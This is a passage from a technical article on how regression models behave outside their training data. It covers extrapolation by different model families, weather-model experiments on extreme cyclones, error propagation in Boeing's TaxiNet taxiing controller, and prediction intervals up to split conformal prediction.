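The weights also have to cover every condition that affects the error. Suppose the mean error at dusk is 3 m on wet runways and 1 m on dry ones. A quarter of the dusk test images show a wet runway, which gives the dusk average of 1.5 m. In a rainy season when three quarters of dusk operation is on wet runways, the dusk average rises to 2.5 m and the overall average to 1.35 m. A developer who weights only by time of day would still calculate an overall average of 0.85 m.

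Importance weighting fails for a condition with no training or test examples, because calculating that condition's weight would require dividing by zero. *Extrapolation in Statistical Learning with Extreme Value Theory* (Engelke, Gnecco and Sabourin, 2026) lists the usual ways of adapting a model to a new distribution, most of which need data from that distribution, assume that its inputs lie within the region the training data cover, or assume a known causal structure.

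### What models do outside their data

If a fraction $\pi$ of the operation takes place in conditions absent from the data, the error in use is

$$R_{\text{use}}=(1-\pi)\,R_{\text{known}}+\pi\,R_{\text{new}}.$$

If $R_{\text{known}}=0.265$ m and new conditions make up 2% of the operation, with an error of 10 m there, the average error is 0.46 m. The test data contain no information about $R_{\text{new}}$. Engelke and colleagues explain that flexible models such as neural networks assume almost nothing about the process behind the data, so their behaviour is arbitrary where data are missing, and any statistical guarantee there needs further assumptions. In practice, the model's design determines what it predicts there.

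Each unit in a ReLU network outputs $\max(0,z)$, where $z$ is a weighted sum of the unit's inputs. The network's output is therefore made of straight pieces joined at kinks, and it continues in a straight line beyond the last kink. In *How Neural Networks Extrapolate*, Xu, Zhang and colleagues (2020) proved that a two-layer network approaches a straight line along any direction from the origin, and that the deviation in slope at distance $t$ shrinks in proportion to $1/t$. The proof assumes an infinitely wide network trained in infinitesimally small steps. In their experiments with ordinary networks, straight lines fitted the predictions outside the training range almost perfectly ($R^2$ above 0.99).

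These networks did not extrapolate quadratic, cosine or square-root targets, but they did extrapolate linear ones when the training inputs covered every direction from the origin. Errors were much larger when one input was constant in training or when inputs took only one sign. For example, an engine model trained at a single air temperature has no data on the effect of temperature, even if that effect is linear.

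Other activation functions (the non-linear steps in a network) have different limits. Xu and colleagues found that networks built from the S-shaped tanh function extrapolated a tanh target well but not other targets. In *Exactness at Inference*, Rocha, Dutra and colleagues (2026) measured a GELU network and found that its predictions diverged on both sides, although the GELU itself, a smooth relative of the ReLU, levels off on one side.

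The predictions of tree ensembles stay constant outside the range of the training data. The outermost region of each tree has no outer edge, so every input beyond the last split gets the same prediction. A random forest averages many trees, and each of its predictions is an average of training targets, so it can never exceed the largest target.

A Gaussian process starts from a prior mean, the value it predicts without data, and adjusts it according to how similar a new input is to each training input. A function called the kernel defines this similarity, and a common choice is $\exp(-d^2/2\ell^2)$, where $d$ is the distance between two inputs and $\ell$ is a length scale. With this kernel, a prior mean of zero and a single exact training value of 10, the prediction is 6.1 at a distance of one length scale and 0.1 at three. Far from all training data, the prediction returns to the prior mean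 and the stated uncertainty rises to its prior level. This rise is a warning that users don't get from an ordinary network or forest, which outputs only a single value.

| Model family | Behaviour beyond the training range | Prediction at $x=10$ (true value 100) |
|---|---|---|
| ReLU network | Continues at its last slope, about 8 | About 64 |
| Tree ensemble | Stays at its last value | About 16 |
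| Gaussian process with $\ell=1$ | Returns to its prior mean | About 5.3 |

*Approximate predictions for $y=x^2$ after a close fit to evenly spread inputs from 0 to 4, with the average training target as the prior mean.*

### Gaps inside the training range

An input can also fall in a gap in the training data, with similar inputs on both sides. A straight line that joins the two edges of a gap of width $h$ has an error of at most $h^2\max|f''|/8$, where $f''$ is the second derivative of the true function. For $y=x^2$ and a gap of width 2, the error is at most 1. For the same function, a tangent line extended past the edge of the data has an error of 4 at a distance of 2 from the edge, and the error grows with the square of the distance.

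This comparison favours gaps somewhat, because a trained network need not join the edges with a straight line. When Rocha and colleagues trained small ReLU networks on $x^2$, the largest errors were between 1.3 and 14.9 times those of the best function with the same number of straight pieces. With the network's size fixed, increasing the training set from 5 to 150 points reduced the error from 0.399 to 0.052 but added only two kinks, so most of the improvement came from placing the kinks better. A gap contains no data to guide that placement. A tree jumps from one value to the other somewhere in the gap, and a Gaussian process moves towards its prior mean if the gap is several length scales wide.

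When a model has many inputs, gaps in its training data are unavoidable. Rocha and colleagues note that keeping the error below $\varepsilon$ with $d$ inputs takes on the order of $\varepsilon^{-d/2}$ straight pieces, each of which needs data to position it. For ten inputs and an error of 0.01, that is about ten billion pieces. A combination of readings can also be new even when each reading is ordinary. For example, an engine may have run hot at low load and cool at high load during training, but never hot at high load.

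### A bound on the rise in error

A developer without true values from the new conditions might still want an upper limit on the error there. One such limit uses a Lipschitz constant $L$, the steepest rate at which a function can change. Suppose that $|e(x)-e(x')|\le L\lVert x-x'\rVert$ for every pair of inputs. The Wasserstein distance $W_1$ is the smallest average distance by which one would have to move the training inputs to give them the distribution in use. Moving an input by a distance $d$ changes its expected error by at most $Ld$, so

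$$R_{\text{use}}\le R_{\text{train}}+L\,W_1(p_{\text{train}},p_{\text{use}}).$$

The bound assumes that the relationship between input and target stays the same and that $L$ holds everywhere, including where there are no data. For absolute error and a target without random scatter, $L$ can be the sum of the steepest slopes of the model and the true function. A developer can calculate an upper limit on the model's slope, but the true function is unknown.

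The bound can be exact in a simple case. Suppose the regressor's only input is brightness, which differs by one unit between daylight and dusk. The error rises by 1.3 m over that unit, and 45% of the inputs have to move, so the bound is $0.265+1.3\times0.45=0.85$ m, which equals the true error.

For images, this bound is usually far too loose. A greyscale frame of 360 by 200 pixels has 72,000 inputs. If dusk darkens every pixel by 0.2 on a scale from 0 to 1, the distance between the two images is $0.2\sqrt{72{,}000}\approx54$. The constant $L$ has to cover the steepest direction, including pixel patterns that no camera would record. Even if $L$ were only 1 m per unit of distance, the bound would be about 54 m. $W_1$ is also hard to estimate from samples, because the number of images needed grows very quickly with the number of inputs.

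*Bridging the Gap Between Approximation and Learning via Optimal Approximation* (2024) gives a bound for ReLU networks outside the region where every input lies between 0 and 1. The bound grows with distance from that region at a rate that depends on the smoothness of the target and the network. The theorem proves that such a network exists, but not that training will find it.

### Removing the strongest storms from training

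A direct way to test extrapolation is to remove part of the range from the training data and test the model there. Sun, Hassanzadeh and colleagues did this with FourCastNet in *Can AI weather models predict out-of-distribution gray swan tropical cyclones?* (2025). FourCastNet is a neural network that predicts the state of the atmosphere six hours ahead and makes longer forecasts from its own outputs. They used data from ERA5, a reconstruction of past weather that combines observations with a physical model.

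Stronger tropical cyclones have lower air pressure at their centres. Sun and colleagues took data for 1979 to 2015 and removed every sample with a sea-level pressure below 988 hPa anywhere in the tropics. This removed a quarter of the samples and nearly all cyclones of Categories 3 to 5. For a control set, they removed the same number of samples at random but kept the strong storms. For two further sets, they removed strong storms only in the Western Pacific or only in the North Atlantic. They trained five networks on each of these four sets and five on the full data, then tested all 25 on 20 Category 5 storms from 2018 to 2023.

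Networks trained on the full and control sets forecast the storms' intensification fairly well but consistently underestimated its strength. Networks trained without strong storms forecast pressures that barely fell below 980 hPa. For Hurricane Lee, whose pressure reached 960 hPa in ERA5 according to a shorter account by Sun, Hassanzadeh and colleagues, every forecast from these networks began with the storm weakening. When started from a storm stronger than any in their training data, the networks predicted that it would weaken towards the strengths they had trained on. Simple ReLU networks instead extrapolate in a straight line, so the behaviour of a model family is a poor guide to the behaviour of a large network that takes its own outputs as inputs.

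The control rules out the smaller training set as the cause. The range of pressures alone doesn't explain the failure either, because storms outside the tropics with equally low pressures remained in the training data, though their pressure and wind are related differently. Networks trained without strong storms from only one ocean basin did much better in that basin, and in the Western Pacific they matched the full-data networks on 3 of 13 storms. The experiment covers one model and one kind of extreme, since each network took about a week to train on four graphics processors.

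An input can therefore exceed the local record without being new to the model. In *Predicting regional gray swans via translocation*, Sun, Hassanzadeh and colleagues (2026) studied the storm that flooded Dubai in April 2024. It brought 60 mm of rain in 12 hours, averaged over a box 100 km wide, while the maximum there in the training data was 33 mm. Wind and humidity were each within their local ranges, but the northward transport of moisture, which depends on both, was unprecedented. Two AI weather models, GraphCast and AIFS, still forecast more than 50 mm five days ahead, while a third, FuXi, forecast less than 33 mm. Sun, Hassanzadeh and colleagues attribute the two successes to similar storms of equal or greater strength elsewhere in the Northern Hemisphere, which were in the training data. This evidence is less direct than the removal experiment because they did not retrain GraphCast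 or AIFS without those storms, which would have taken too much computing power.

Later studies of AI systems that forecast a range of possible outcomes are more favourable. *Beyond the record* (Van Velthoven, Decancq and colleagues, 2026) compared four such systems with the European weather centre's physics-based ensemble on local records set in 2022. The AI systems scored better on heat and cold at almost every lead time and margin beyond the record, but their advantage on wind shrank at larger margins and longer lead times. Because the records were local, the training data may have included similar conditions from elsewhere. By contrast, *Generated storm lifecycles fill the rare-event tail of short rainfall records* (2026) withheld the 96 most extreme storm windows from a rainfall generator's training data, and the generator still produced storms in the excluded region. However, producing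 plausible extreme storms is easier than predicting the strength of a particular one.

Van Velthoven and colleagues also point out that selecting test cases by their outcome can make even a good forecast look biased. A model trained on squared error learns to predict the average of the possible outcomes. Suppose that average is 38 °C and the outcomes are normally distributed with a standard deviation of 2 °C. When the temperature passes 40 °C, it averages about 41 °C, so even a perfect forecast of the mean is about 3 °C too low. This effect may explain part of the underestimate in all the FourCastNet forecasts. It doesn't explain the difference between the networks trained with and without strong storms, because Sun and colleagues tested both on the same 20 cases.

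### Why equally accurate models disagree

Networks trained with and without strong storms had similar errors on global weather, tropical weather and weaker storms. Test error cannot distinguish models that differ only where test data are few or absent. If two models each have a root mean squared error of $r$ on the test distribution, their outputs differ there by at most $2r$ in root mean square, but this limit does not apply after the distribution shifts.

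*What Do Learned Models Measure?* (Žliobaitė, 2026) compares two linear models trained on a public record of air-quality readings. Each model estimated temperature from humidity and a different pair of chemical sensors. Žliobaitė trained both on the first 60% of the record and tested them on the last 20%, leaving a gap so that the sensors' behaviour had time to change. The models had similar mean squared errors in both periods, and their errors grew similarly when Žliobaitė added noise to the inputs. But the difference between their outputs varied systematically with the true temperature. Replacing one model with the other would therefore change the reported temperatures in a way that neither model's average error reveals.

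Žliobaitė concludes that the two models do not measure a single well-defined quantity. The experiment better supports a narrower claim, because it tests one pair of models on one dataset, and a change in the weather between the two periods could have contributed to the pattern along with sensor drift.

If two models' predictions for the same input differ by $D$, at least one of them is wrong by $D/2$ or more, so disagreement reveals error even when the true value is unknown. Agreement doesn't show that the predictions are accurate, because models trained on the same data can share an error. For example, all five networks trained without strong storms wrongly predicted that Hurricane Lee would weaken at first, although each had started from different random weights.

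### Whether a lower test error means a lower error in use

Developers usually choose the model with the lowest nominal error, which assumes that it will also have the lowest error after a shift. The main support for this assumption comes from image classification, where researchers have compared many classifiers on a standard test set and a shifted one. Accuracy on the shifted set often increases almost linearly with accuracy on the standard set.

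In the dusk example, this would hold for regression if better models reduced the daylight and dusk errors by the same proportion. The error at equal parts daylight and dusk would then always be 3.2 times the nominal error, and both measures would rank the models identically. But a model with errors of 0.1 m in daylight and 2 m at dusk has a nominal error of 0.195 m, which is better than the original model's 0.265 m. Its error in the equal mix is 1.05 m, which is worse than the original model's 0.85 m.

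Weather forecasting provides some evidence for the link in regression. Wessel, Spuler and colleagues (2026), in *Probabilistic AI models outperform numerical weather prediction models on record breaking heat*, compared two AI systems and a statistically corrected physics-based ensemble with the uncorrected ensemble. For forecasts three days ahead, the three improved the overall temperature score by 25%, 17% and 14% respectively, and the score for predicting whether a heat record would occur by 24%, 21% and 14%. *Can AI Forecast the Extremes?* (2026), which covers 178 tropical cyclones, also reports that two AI systems had a larger advantage over the physics-based ensemble near cyclones than globally.

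The order was the same in Wessel and colleagues' comparison, but the gap between the second AI system and the corrected ensemble grew from three percentage points to seven. A few systems with different designs and training data are also weak evidence for a general rule. The FourCastNet experiment is stronger evidence against such a rule, because its networks differed only in their training data and had similar nominal errors but very different errors on Category 5 storms. The comparison of flattened and correct slopes at different noise levels showed that sensor changes can also reverse a ranking.

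The link is therefore most plausible when the shift only changes the proportions of known conditions and the models have similar strengths and weaknesses. Even then, it can help a developer choose between models but doesn't give the size of the error. A developer who knows only the nominal error of 0.265 m can't calculate the 0.85 m error without the separate errors for daylight and dusk.

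## What prediction errors do inside a control loop

In a control loop, each prediction affects the next recorded input. Independent errors partly cancel over time, but constant errors keep pushing the system in the same direction. Nominal error doesn't distinguish between the two because it is computed on each prediction separately.

The difference is easiest to see in TaxiNet, Boeing's experimental taxiing system. Researchers have used it as a test case since 2020, including for shift detectors and assurance cases (structured arguments that a system is safe), and were still publishing work on it in 2026.

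### TaxiNet's steering law

Several networks share the name TaxiNet. Boeing's takes colour images of 360 by 200 pixels. The one that Katz, Corso and colleagues (2021) studied in *Verification of Image-based Neural Network Controllers Using Generative Models* takes greyscale images of only 8 by 16 pixels. Both estimate the aircraft's sideways offset $p$ and heading error $\theta$. In the version with small images, the controller multiplies the two estimates, $\hat p$ and $\hat\theta$, by fixed weights to get the steering angle:

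$$\phi=-0.74\,\hat p-0.44\,\hat\theta.$$

The aircraft taxis at 5 m/s and has 5 m between its front and back wheels. Over a time step $\Delta t$ its position and heading change by

$$p\leftarrow p+5\,\Delta t\sin\theta,\qquad \theta\leftarrow\theta+\Delta t\tan\phi.$$

Sources differ on the units of heading. Katz and colleagues collected images at headings from −30 to 30 degrees, but *Stochastic World Models for Verifying Vision-Based Neural Feedback Systems* (2026) defines the heading error in radians. If the whole control law were in radians, a 1 m offset would produce a steering angle of 42°. *GUARDIAN* (2026), which uses the same weights, limits the steering angle to 12°, so degrees are the more plausible unit.

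### Equal average errors with unequal effects

Suppose the estimates are always too high, by $b_p$ for offset and $b_\theta$ for heading. The aircraft settles where it travels parallel to the centreline and the controller calls for no steering:

$$0.74\,(p+b_p)+0.44\,b_\theta=0,\qquad\text{so}\qquad p=-b_p-\frac{0.44}{0.74}\,b_\theta.$$

Constant errors of 0.8 m and 1° give $p=-0.8-0.59=-1.39$ m, which uses up nearly all of Boeing's 1.5 m limit. At that point the network reports an offset of −0.59 m and a heading error of 1°. These cancel in the steering law, so the controller makes no correction. If the two errors have opposite signs, the aircraft settles only 0.21 m from the line. (With heading in radians, an error of 1° would contribute just 0.01 m, and the aircraft would settle 0.81 m away.)

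Independent errors of the same size do much less. For small angles, the steering law and the equations of motion combine into

$$\ddot p+0.44\,\dot p+0.065\,p=-0.065\,e_p-0.038\,e_\theta,$$

where $e_p$ and $e_\theta$ are the current errors and dots mark rates of change. This equation also describes a damped spring that takes several seconds to respond to a push. An error in one reading steers the aircraft slightly wrong until the next reading, and later errors often steer it back.

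The amount of filtering depends on how often the controller acts. *Verification of Neural Network Control Systems in Continuous Time* (2024) notes that earlier work assumed one update per second, while GUARDIAN uses ten.

| Errors with a root mean square of 0.8 m and 1° | Aircraft's distance from the line |
|---|---|
| Constant, same sign | 1.39 m |
| Constant, opposite signs | 0.21 m |
| Independent, one reading per second | Standard deviation of 0.30 m |
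| Independent, ten readings per second | Standard deviation of 0.09 m |

*Calculated from the steering law in degrees, for small angles.*

Errors that vary slowly behave almost like constant ones. If the offset error swings between −0.8 m and 0.8 m every five seconds, the aircraft moves about 0.03 m to either side. If each swing takes a minute, the aircraft moves 0.73 m.

The same mean absolute error can therefore lead to very different outcomes. *Closed-loop Analysis of Vision-based Autonomous Systems* (Păsăreanu, Mangal and colleagues, 2023) reports mean absolute errors of 1.185 m and 7.86° on 11,108 images from Boeing. Under this steering law, constant errors of that size and the same sign would put the aircraft 5.9 m off the line. If the errors were instead independent and normally distributed, with ten readings per second, the aircraft's position would have a standard deviation of only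 about 0.5 m.

### The VerifAI search

Lighting and runway markings change little from one frame to the next, so the errors they cause tend to persist, and the loop does little to filter them out. In 2020, Fremont and colleagues searched for such conditions with VerifAI, a toolkit that generates test scenarios, runs them in a simulator and measures how close each run comes to breaking a requirement.

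The test runs varied in time of day (6 am to 6 pm), cloud type (six types), amount of rain, and the aircraft's starting position and angle. Each run lasted 30 seconds. Because the aircraft could start up to 8 m from the centreline, the tests used a relaxed version of Boeing's requirement, under which the aircraft had to come within 1.5 m of the line in the first ten seconds and stay there. In more than 4,000 random runs, it met this requirement 55.2% of the time and left the runway 9.1% of the time.

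To find out which component was at fault, Fremont and colleagues gave the controller the true offset and heading instead of the network's estimates. With the true values, every run that had failed before passed. Dim light explained the failures in the early morning. The aircraft veered off completely at about 1,450 m along the runway, where another runway crosses it and hides the markings.

The network also did badly on clear afternoons, although the images were bright. Fremont and colleagues noticed that the aircraft's own shadow appears in the images shortly after noon and moves across them. When they turned off shadows in the simulator, the afternoon fluctuations disappeared.

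They then trained new networks on the same number of images, drawn from the varied conditions of the search. The first passed 82% of runs and left the runway in 3.9%. A second, trained on more evenly spaced conditions, passed 83% and left the runway in 0.6%. A third, trained on extra images of the intersection and the start of the runway, passed 86% and left the runway in 0.5%, but it did worse than the other two on the rest of the runway. When they continued training the first new network with 20% more images, all from the intersection, its pass rate fell from 82% to 73%.

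The retrained networks had an advantage in this comparison because their training images came from much the same range of conditions as the test runs. Their higher pass rates show that the original training data lacked important conditions, but they don't show how the retrained networks would handle a condition the search left out. Fremont and colleagues considered a failure rate of 14% clearly too high for a safety-critical system, and noted that TaxiNet was a prototype not intended for deployment.

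### Views that the network handles badly

A control loop can also steer the aircraft to positions where its network is less accurate. Păsăreanu and colleagues divided the taxiway into five bands and counted how often the network's estimate fell in the correct one. The estimate was correct for 84% of images from the centre band, but for only 25% from the leftmost band and 36% from the rightmost. They attribute the difference to training data that mostly showed the aircraft following the centreline.

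The network usually underestimated large offsets. It placed 38% of the images from the outermost left band in the centre band, and none on the right. These underestimates weaken the steering correction when the aircraft is far from the line. With exact estimates, the steering law halves an offset in about 6 seconds if the aircraft starts parallel to the line. If the network outputs only a quarter of the true offset, this takes about 20 seconds, or 100 m of runway, and the network continues to receive the images on which it performs worst during that time.

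Chakraborty and Bansal (2022), in *Discovering Closed-Loop Failures of Vision-Based Controllers via Reachability Analysis*, mapped the starting states from which the aircraft would eventually leave the runway, which they defined as moving 10 m from the centreline. They divided offset, heading and distance along the runway into a grid of about a million states. For each state they rendered one image and recorded the steering angle that the network and controller produced. They then worked backwards from the states already off the runway, marking every state from which the recorded steering led to one of them. This took about 6.5 hours, compared with an estimated 67.5 days to simulate a run from every state.

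Most of the additional failures caused by the network's estimation errors occurred near the two edges of the runway. When the aircraft was close to an edge and pointed away from the centre, the camera captured only a small part of the runway, and the estimates were unusually poor. The map of unsafe states was symmetrical with perfect estimates, but with the network there were more failures on the right than on the left, because the camera is on the right wing and captures less of the runway from that side.

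One group of failures occurred because the network mistook a painted marking at the side of the runway for the centreline. When Chakraborty and Bansal covered the marking in the images, the aircraft taxied safely from the same starting point. The aircraft was also safer there at night than in the morning, because the marking was too dark to see. Further along, poor light hid the centreline, and the aircraft left the runway from a starting point that was safe in the morning. Random simulation took an average of 145 runs to find one failure caused by the marking.

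### Pixel noise and 381 runs

In *SAVER*, Sivaramakrishnan, Pilipovsky and colleagues (2024) tested TaxiNet with random sensor noise. Their simulated aircraft started 5 m from the centreline with a heading error of 10° and taxied for 100 m, while independent Gaussian noise with a variance of 50 disturbed every pixel of the reduced image. They required the aircraft to finish within 1 m of the line with at least 90% probability.

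They chose the number of runs with the Dvoretzky–Kiefer–Wolfowitz inequality. Let $F(d)$ be the true probability of finishing within a distance $d$ of the line, and $\hat F(d)$ the share of $N$ independent runs that do. Then

$$P\Bigl(\max_d|\hat F(d)-F(d)|>\epsilon\Bigr)\le 2e^{-2N\epsilon^2}.$$

For the right-hand side to be at most $\beta$, the number of runs must satisfy

$$N\ge\frac{\ln(2/\beta)}{2\epsilon^2}.$$

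Sivaramakrishnan and colleagues accepted an error of $\epsilon=0.1$ and a risk of $\beta=0.001$ that the true error is larger. The formula gives $\ln(2000)/0.02=380.05$, so 381 runs are enough. This number doesn't depend on the size of the network or the number of pixels, because the inequality applies only to the final distance in each run.

They concluded that the aircraft did not meet the 1 m limit, which would have to be 1.9 m to include 90% of the runs. Their other method takes the largest distance in 126 runs, 2.25 m, and gives 99.9% confidence that at least 90% of future runs will finish within it.

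With an error $\epsilon$ of 0.1, the true probability of finishing within 1.9 m could be as low as 80%, and 381 runs could confirm a 90% target only if every run passed. Reducing $\epsilon$ to 0.01 would take 38,005 runs, or more than eight days at the original rate of 381 runs in two hours. The result also applies only to one starting point, one stretch of runway and one kind of noise.

With exact estimates, the steering law would bring the aircraft to within 0.1 m of the line over the same distance. The loop filters out independent errors well, so the pixel noise may also have biased the network's estimates, as zero-mean noise can when a model is nonlinear. The experiment doesn't separate this bias from random error in the estimates.

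Pixel changes that an attacker chooses can be more harmful than random ones. In one GUARDIAN simulation, an optimiser selected small disturbances to the images at each step, and the aircraft broke its safety constraints unless an additional filter corrected its steering.

### Designing for the worst errors within a bound

If a developer can bound the regressor's errors, they can analyse what the worst errors within that bound would do. *Robust Verification of Controllers under State Uncertainty via Hamilton-Jacobi Reachability Analysis* (Lin, Pinto and Bansal, 2025) models each estimate as the true state plus an error that can take any value within the bound at each instant. It then calculates the set of states from which some sequence of these errors leads to failure.

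For TaxiNet's steering law and errors of up to 0.8 m and 1°, the worst sequence of errors moves an aircraft that starts on the line by 1.41 m. Constant errors move it almost as far, 1.39 m, because the loop is strongly damped. Halving the weight on heading to 0.22 would reduce the offset from constant errors to 1.10 m, but the aircraft would overshoot more, and errors that changed sign at the worst moments could push it 1.72 m from the line, past Boeing's limit. Lin and colleagues propose choosing a controller's weights by comparing such worst cases.

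Another approach gives the error bound to the controller itself. Suppose a vehicle is at a distance $x$ from a wall, and its velocity $u$ is negative when it moves towards the wall. The rule $u\ge-kx$, with a positive constant $k$, makes the vehicle slow down as it approaches, so that it never reaches the wall. If the controller has only an estimate $\hat x$ that is wrong by at most $\Delta$, it can use

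$$u\ge-k(\hat x-\Delta)$$

instead. Since $\hat x-\Delta$ is never larger than $x$, any velocity that satisfies this rule also satisfies the original one. In effect, the controller treats the wall as $\Delta$ closer than the estimate suggests.

In *Safe Perception-Based Control under Stochastic Sensor Uncertainty using Conformal Prediction*, Yang, Pappas and colleagues (2023) tested a general form of this rule on a simulated model car in a corridor 1.5 m wide. A network estimated the car's position from 64 noisy laser distance readings. They used the network's errors on separate calibration data to calculate an error bound of 0.34 m that should hold at least 75% of the time, and set $\Delta$ to 0.35 m. The car stayed safe in 93 of 100 runs with this margin and 16 of 100 without it.

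The formal guarantee is much weaker than the 93% result. If the bound holds with probability $1-\alpha$ at each control update, the guaranteed probability that it holds for all $m$ updates is $(1-\alpha)^m$, which is below 6% for ten updates when $1-\alpha$ is 75%. The margin exceeds the bound by only 0.01 m, so a car at its top speed of about 1.4 m/s needs a new estimate every 0.007 seconds, or more than 4,000 times in a 30-second run. The guaranteed probability for a whole run is therefore practically zero, and the 93% is evidence only about the simulated conditions.

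### What the margin costs

In the corridor, a margin of 0.35 m on each side leaves the controller 0.8 m for the estimated position. An error bound of 0.75 m would leave no room. Lin and colleagues point out that a controller of this kind may not exist if the error bound is too large.

*Conformal Safety Shielding for Imperfect-Perception Agents* measured a similar drawback in a simulated taxiing task, with a small robot in place of the aircraft. For each image, the network gave a set of possible positions, and a filter called a shield allowed only actions that were safe for all of them. Requiring the sets to contain the true position more often made them larger. The robot then failed less often, but it more often got stuck because no action was safe for every position in the set. A comparison robot's shield used a single position estimate and always allowed at least one action, so that robot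 never got stuck. The robot using sets completed more runs than the comparison robot when the required rate was 95%, but fewer at 99% and 99.5%, where it got stuck more often.

A controller can reduce this drawback by accounting for where errors are smaller. *VISION-SLS* (2026) plans the route and the controller together, using an error bound that depends on the state. In one test, it steered through a region where the estimates were more accurate, which reduced the uncertainty at the end of the route. In Yang and colleagues' model-car setting, it was safe in 100% of runs, though its guarantee also requires a valid error bound.

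### When the bound no longer holds

Distribution shift can make the bound too small. Suppose the model car's estimate puts it 0.35 m from the wall, the closest its controller allows. If a change in the sensor has raised the error to 0.5 m, the car may already have hit the wall. The controller cannot detect this, because it measures its margin from the wrong estimate. In the taxiing example, an increase in the constant offset error from 0.8 m to 1.0 m moves the aircraft from 1.39 m to 1.59 m off the line, which is outside the limit.

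The controller can cause such a shift itself. The shielding study's calibration images came from a robot that chose its actions at random, without a shield. Once the shield restricts those actions, the robot reaches different positions and records different images, so the stated rate may no longer hold. The study suggests repeatedly collecting new calibration data with the shield in place and recalculating the sets, but leaves this, and the safety guarantee that depends on it, to future work.

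Some recent methods model or correct the errors instead of only bounding them. *Control Analysis and Design for Autonomous Vehicles Subject to Imperfect AI-Based Perception* (Yan, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) models missed detections and measurement noise as random processes and derives conditions under which the vehicle remains stable. This random noise doesn't represent a constant offset, which is more harmful than random noise under TaxiNet's steering law.

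*Correcting Learning-based Perception for Safety* (2026) adjusts the network's output for environmental conditions before the controller uses it. This could remove a constant error without requiring a wider margin, but experts have to name the relevant conditions in advance, which for TaxiNet would have included the aircraft's own shadow.

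## Prediction intervals and how they fail under shift

A prediction interval is a range, given with each prediction, that should contain the true value at a stated rate. Coverage is the share of cases in which it does. If a position regressor outputs 2.0 m with a 90% interval from 1.4 m to 2.6 m, a controller can keep a margin of 0.6 m, as long as coverage in use is about 90%. In two benchmarks of regression models, coverage was close to the stated rate on data like the training data but often far below it after a shift.

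### Noise in the data and lack of knowledge

A prediction can be uncertain because the target varies even among cases with the same input. Researchers call this aleatoric uncertainty, and more training data do not reduce it. A prediction can also be uncertain because the training data leave open which function is right, which is epistemic uncertainty. More data from the right conditions do reduce that. Bramlage and Curio (2025), in *Principled Input-Output-Conditioned Post-Hoc Uncertainty Estimation for Regression Networks*, write the total as

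$$\mathrm{Var}(y\mid x,\mathcal D)=\sigma^2(x)+\mathrm{Var}_\theta[\mu_\theta(x)].$$

Here $\mathcal D$ is the training data, $\sigma^2(x)$ is the noise variance, and the last term is the variance among the predictions of the models $\mu_\theta$ that plausibly fit the data. If the standard deviation is 0.3 m for the noise and 0.4 m for the models' predictions, the total standard deviation is 0.5 m.

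When inputs move away from the training data, disagreement among plausible models should grow. But a sensor offset may raise neither this disagreement nor the estimated noise. If the shifted reading still resembles the training data, every plausible model gives much the same wrong output, with the usual noise estimate.

### Gaussian outputs, quantiles and ensembles

A network can output two numbers for each input, a mean $\mu(x)$ and a variance $\sigma^2(x)$. Training minimises the average of

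$$\frac{(y-\mu(x))^2}{2\sigma^2(x)}+\tfrac12\log\sigma^2(x).$$

The first term is large when the variance is too small for the error, and the second rises with the variance. For a fixed $\mu$, the loss is lowest when $\sigma^2(x)$ equals the mean squared error at $x$. If the errors are normally distributed, the 90% interval is $\mu\pm1.645\,\sigma$. Bramlage and Curio point out that this loss captures only the noise. The network learns $\sigma$ from errors on training inputs, so training does not determine $\sigma$ where there are no such inputs. They also warn that when the mean and variance are trained jointly, a poor estimate of either distorts the other. They avoid this by fitting the mean first and then the variance with a second network.

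Quantile regression predicts the two ends of the interval directly, without assuming a normal distribution. For a 90% interval, the lower end should exceed the target 5% of the time and the upper end 95% of the time. The training loss for a quantile $q$ at level $\tau$ is $\tau(y-q)$ when the target $y$ is above $q$ and $(1-\tau)(q-y)$ when it is below. At $\tau=0.95$, the loss for an output that is too low is 19 times the loss for one that is too high by the same amount, so raising $q$ lowers the average loss until only 5% of targets are above it. Like the Gaussian loss, this loss captures only the scatter in the training data.

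An ensemble adds an estimate of the missing knowledge. A developer trains $M$ networks from different random starting weights and combines their outputs:

$$\hat\mu=\frac1M\sum_{i=1}^M\mu_i,\qquad \hat\sigma^2=\frac1M\sum_{i=1}^M\bigl[(\mu_i-\hat\mu)^2+\sigma_i^2\bigr].$$

Suppose five networks predict 1.0, 1.4, 1.5, 1.6 and 2.0 m, each with a noise estimate of 0.3 m. Their mean is 1.5 m and the combined standard deviation is 0.44 m, so the 90% interval runs from 0.78 to 2.22 m. A single network with the same noise estimate would give a 90% interval of only ±0.49 m around its prediction.

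Bramlage and Curio compared an ensemble with their add-on variance network for estimating depth in photographs. When an ordinary photograph was randomly paired with one flipped left to right, the ensemble gave the flipped one higher uncertainty 97% of the time, and the add-on network did so 79% of the time. But disagreement among an ensemble's networks reveals an unfamiliar input only if they happen to extrapolate differently.

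### Split conformal prediction

None of these methods guarantees its coverage, because each depends on how well training went. Split conformal prediction adds a guarantee to any trained regressor $f$ by measuring its errors on data kept out of training. For a miss rate of at most $\alpha$, the steps are:

1. Set aside $K$ calibration examples and train $f$ on the rest.
2. Compute the absolute error of $f$ on each calibration example and sort the errors.
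3. Take the $k$-th smallest error, where $k$ is $(K+1)(1-\alpha)$ rounded up, and call it $q$.
4. For each new input, output the interval $f(x)\pm q$.

Suppose the nine calibration errors of a position regressor are 0.05, 0.10, 0.12, 0.20, 0.25, 0.30, 0.45, 0.60 and 1.10 m. For 80% coverage, $k=10\times0.8=8$, so $q$ is the eighth-smallest error, 0.60 m, and a prediction of 2.0 m gets the interval from 1.4 to 2.6 m. For 90% coverage, $k=9$ and $q$ is 1.10 m. For 95%, $k$ rounds up to 10, but there are only nine errors, so the interval is infinite.

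The guarantee follows from counting ranks. If the new example comes from the same source as the nine, its error is equally likely to take any of the ten places in the combined ranking (ignoring ties). The error is at most $q$ exactly when it is among the eight smallest, which has a probability of 8 in 10. The argument doesn't depend on the model's accuracy or on the shape of the error distribution, so even a bad model gets valid intervals, though they are wide.

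The 80% coverage is an average over possible calibration sets. True coverage varies from set to set, with a standard deviation of 12 percentage points for sets of nine errors and 1.3 points for sets of 999.

This basic version gives every input an interval of the same width. Conformalised quantile regression (CQR) instead starts from a quantile interval $[L(x),U(x)]$. Its score for a calibration example is $\max(L(x)-y,\;y-U(x))$, the distance by which the target lies outside the interval, or a negative number if it lies inside. Moving both ends outward by the $k$-th smallest score gives the same guarantee and makes the intervals wider where the data are noisier.

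### Where the guarantee depends on exchangeability

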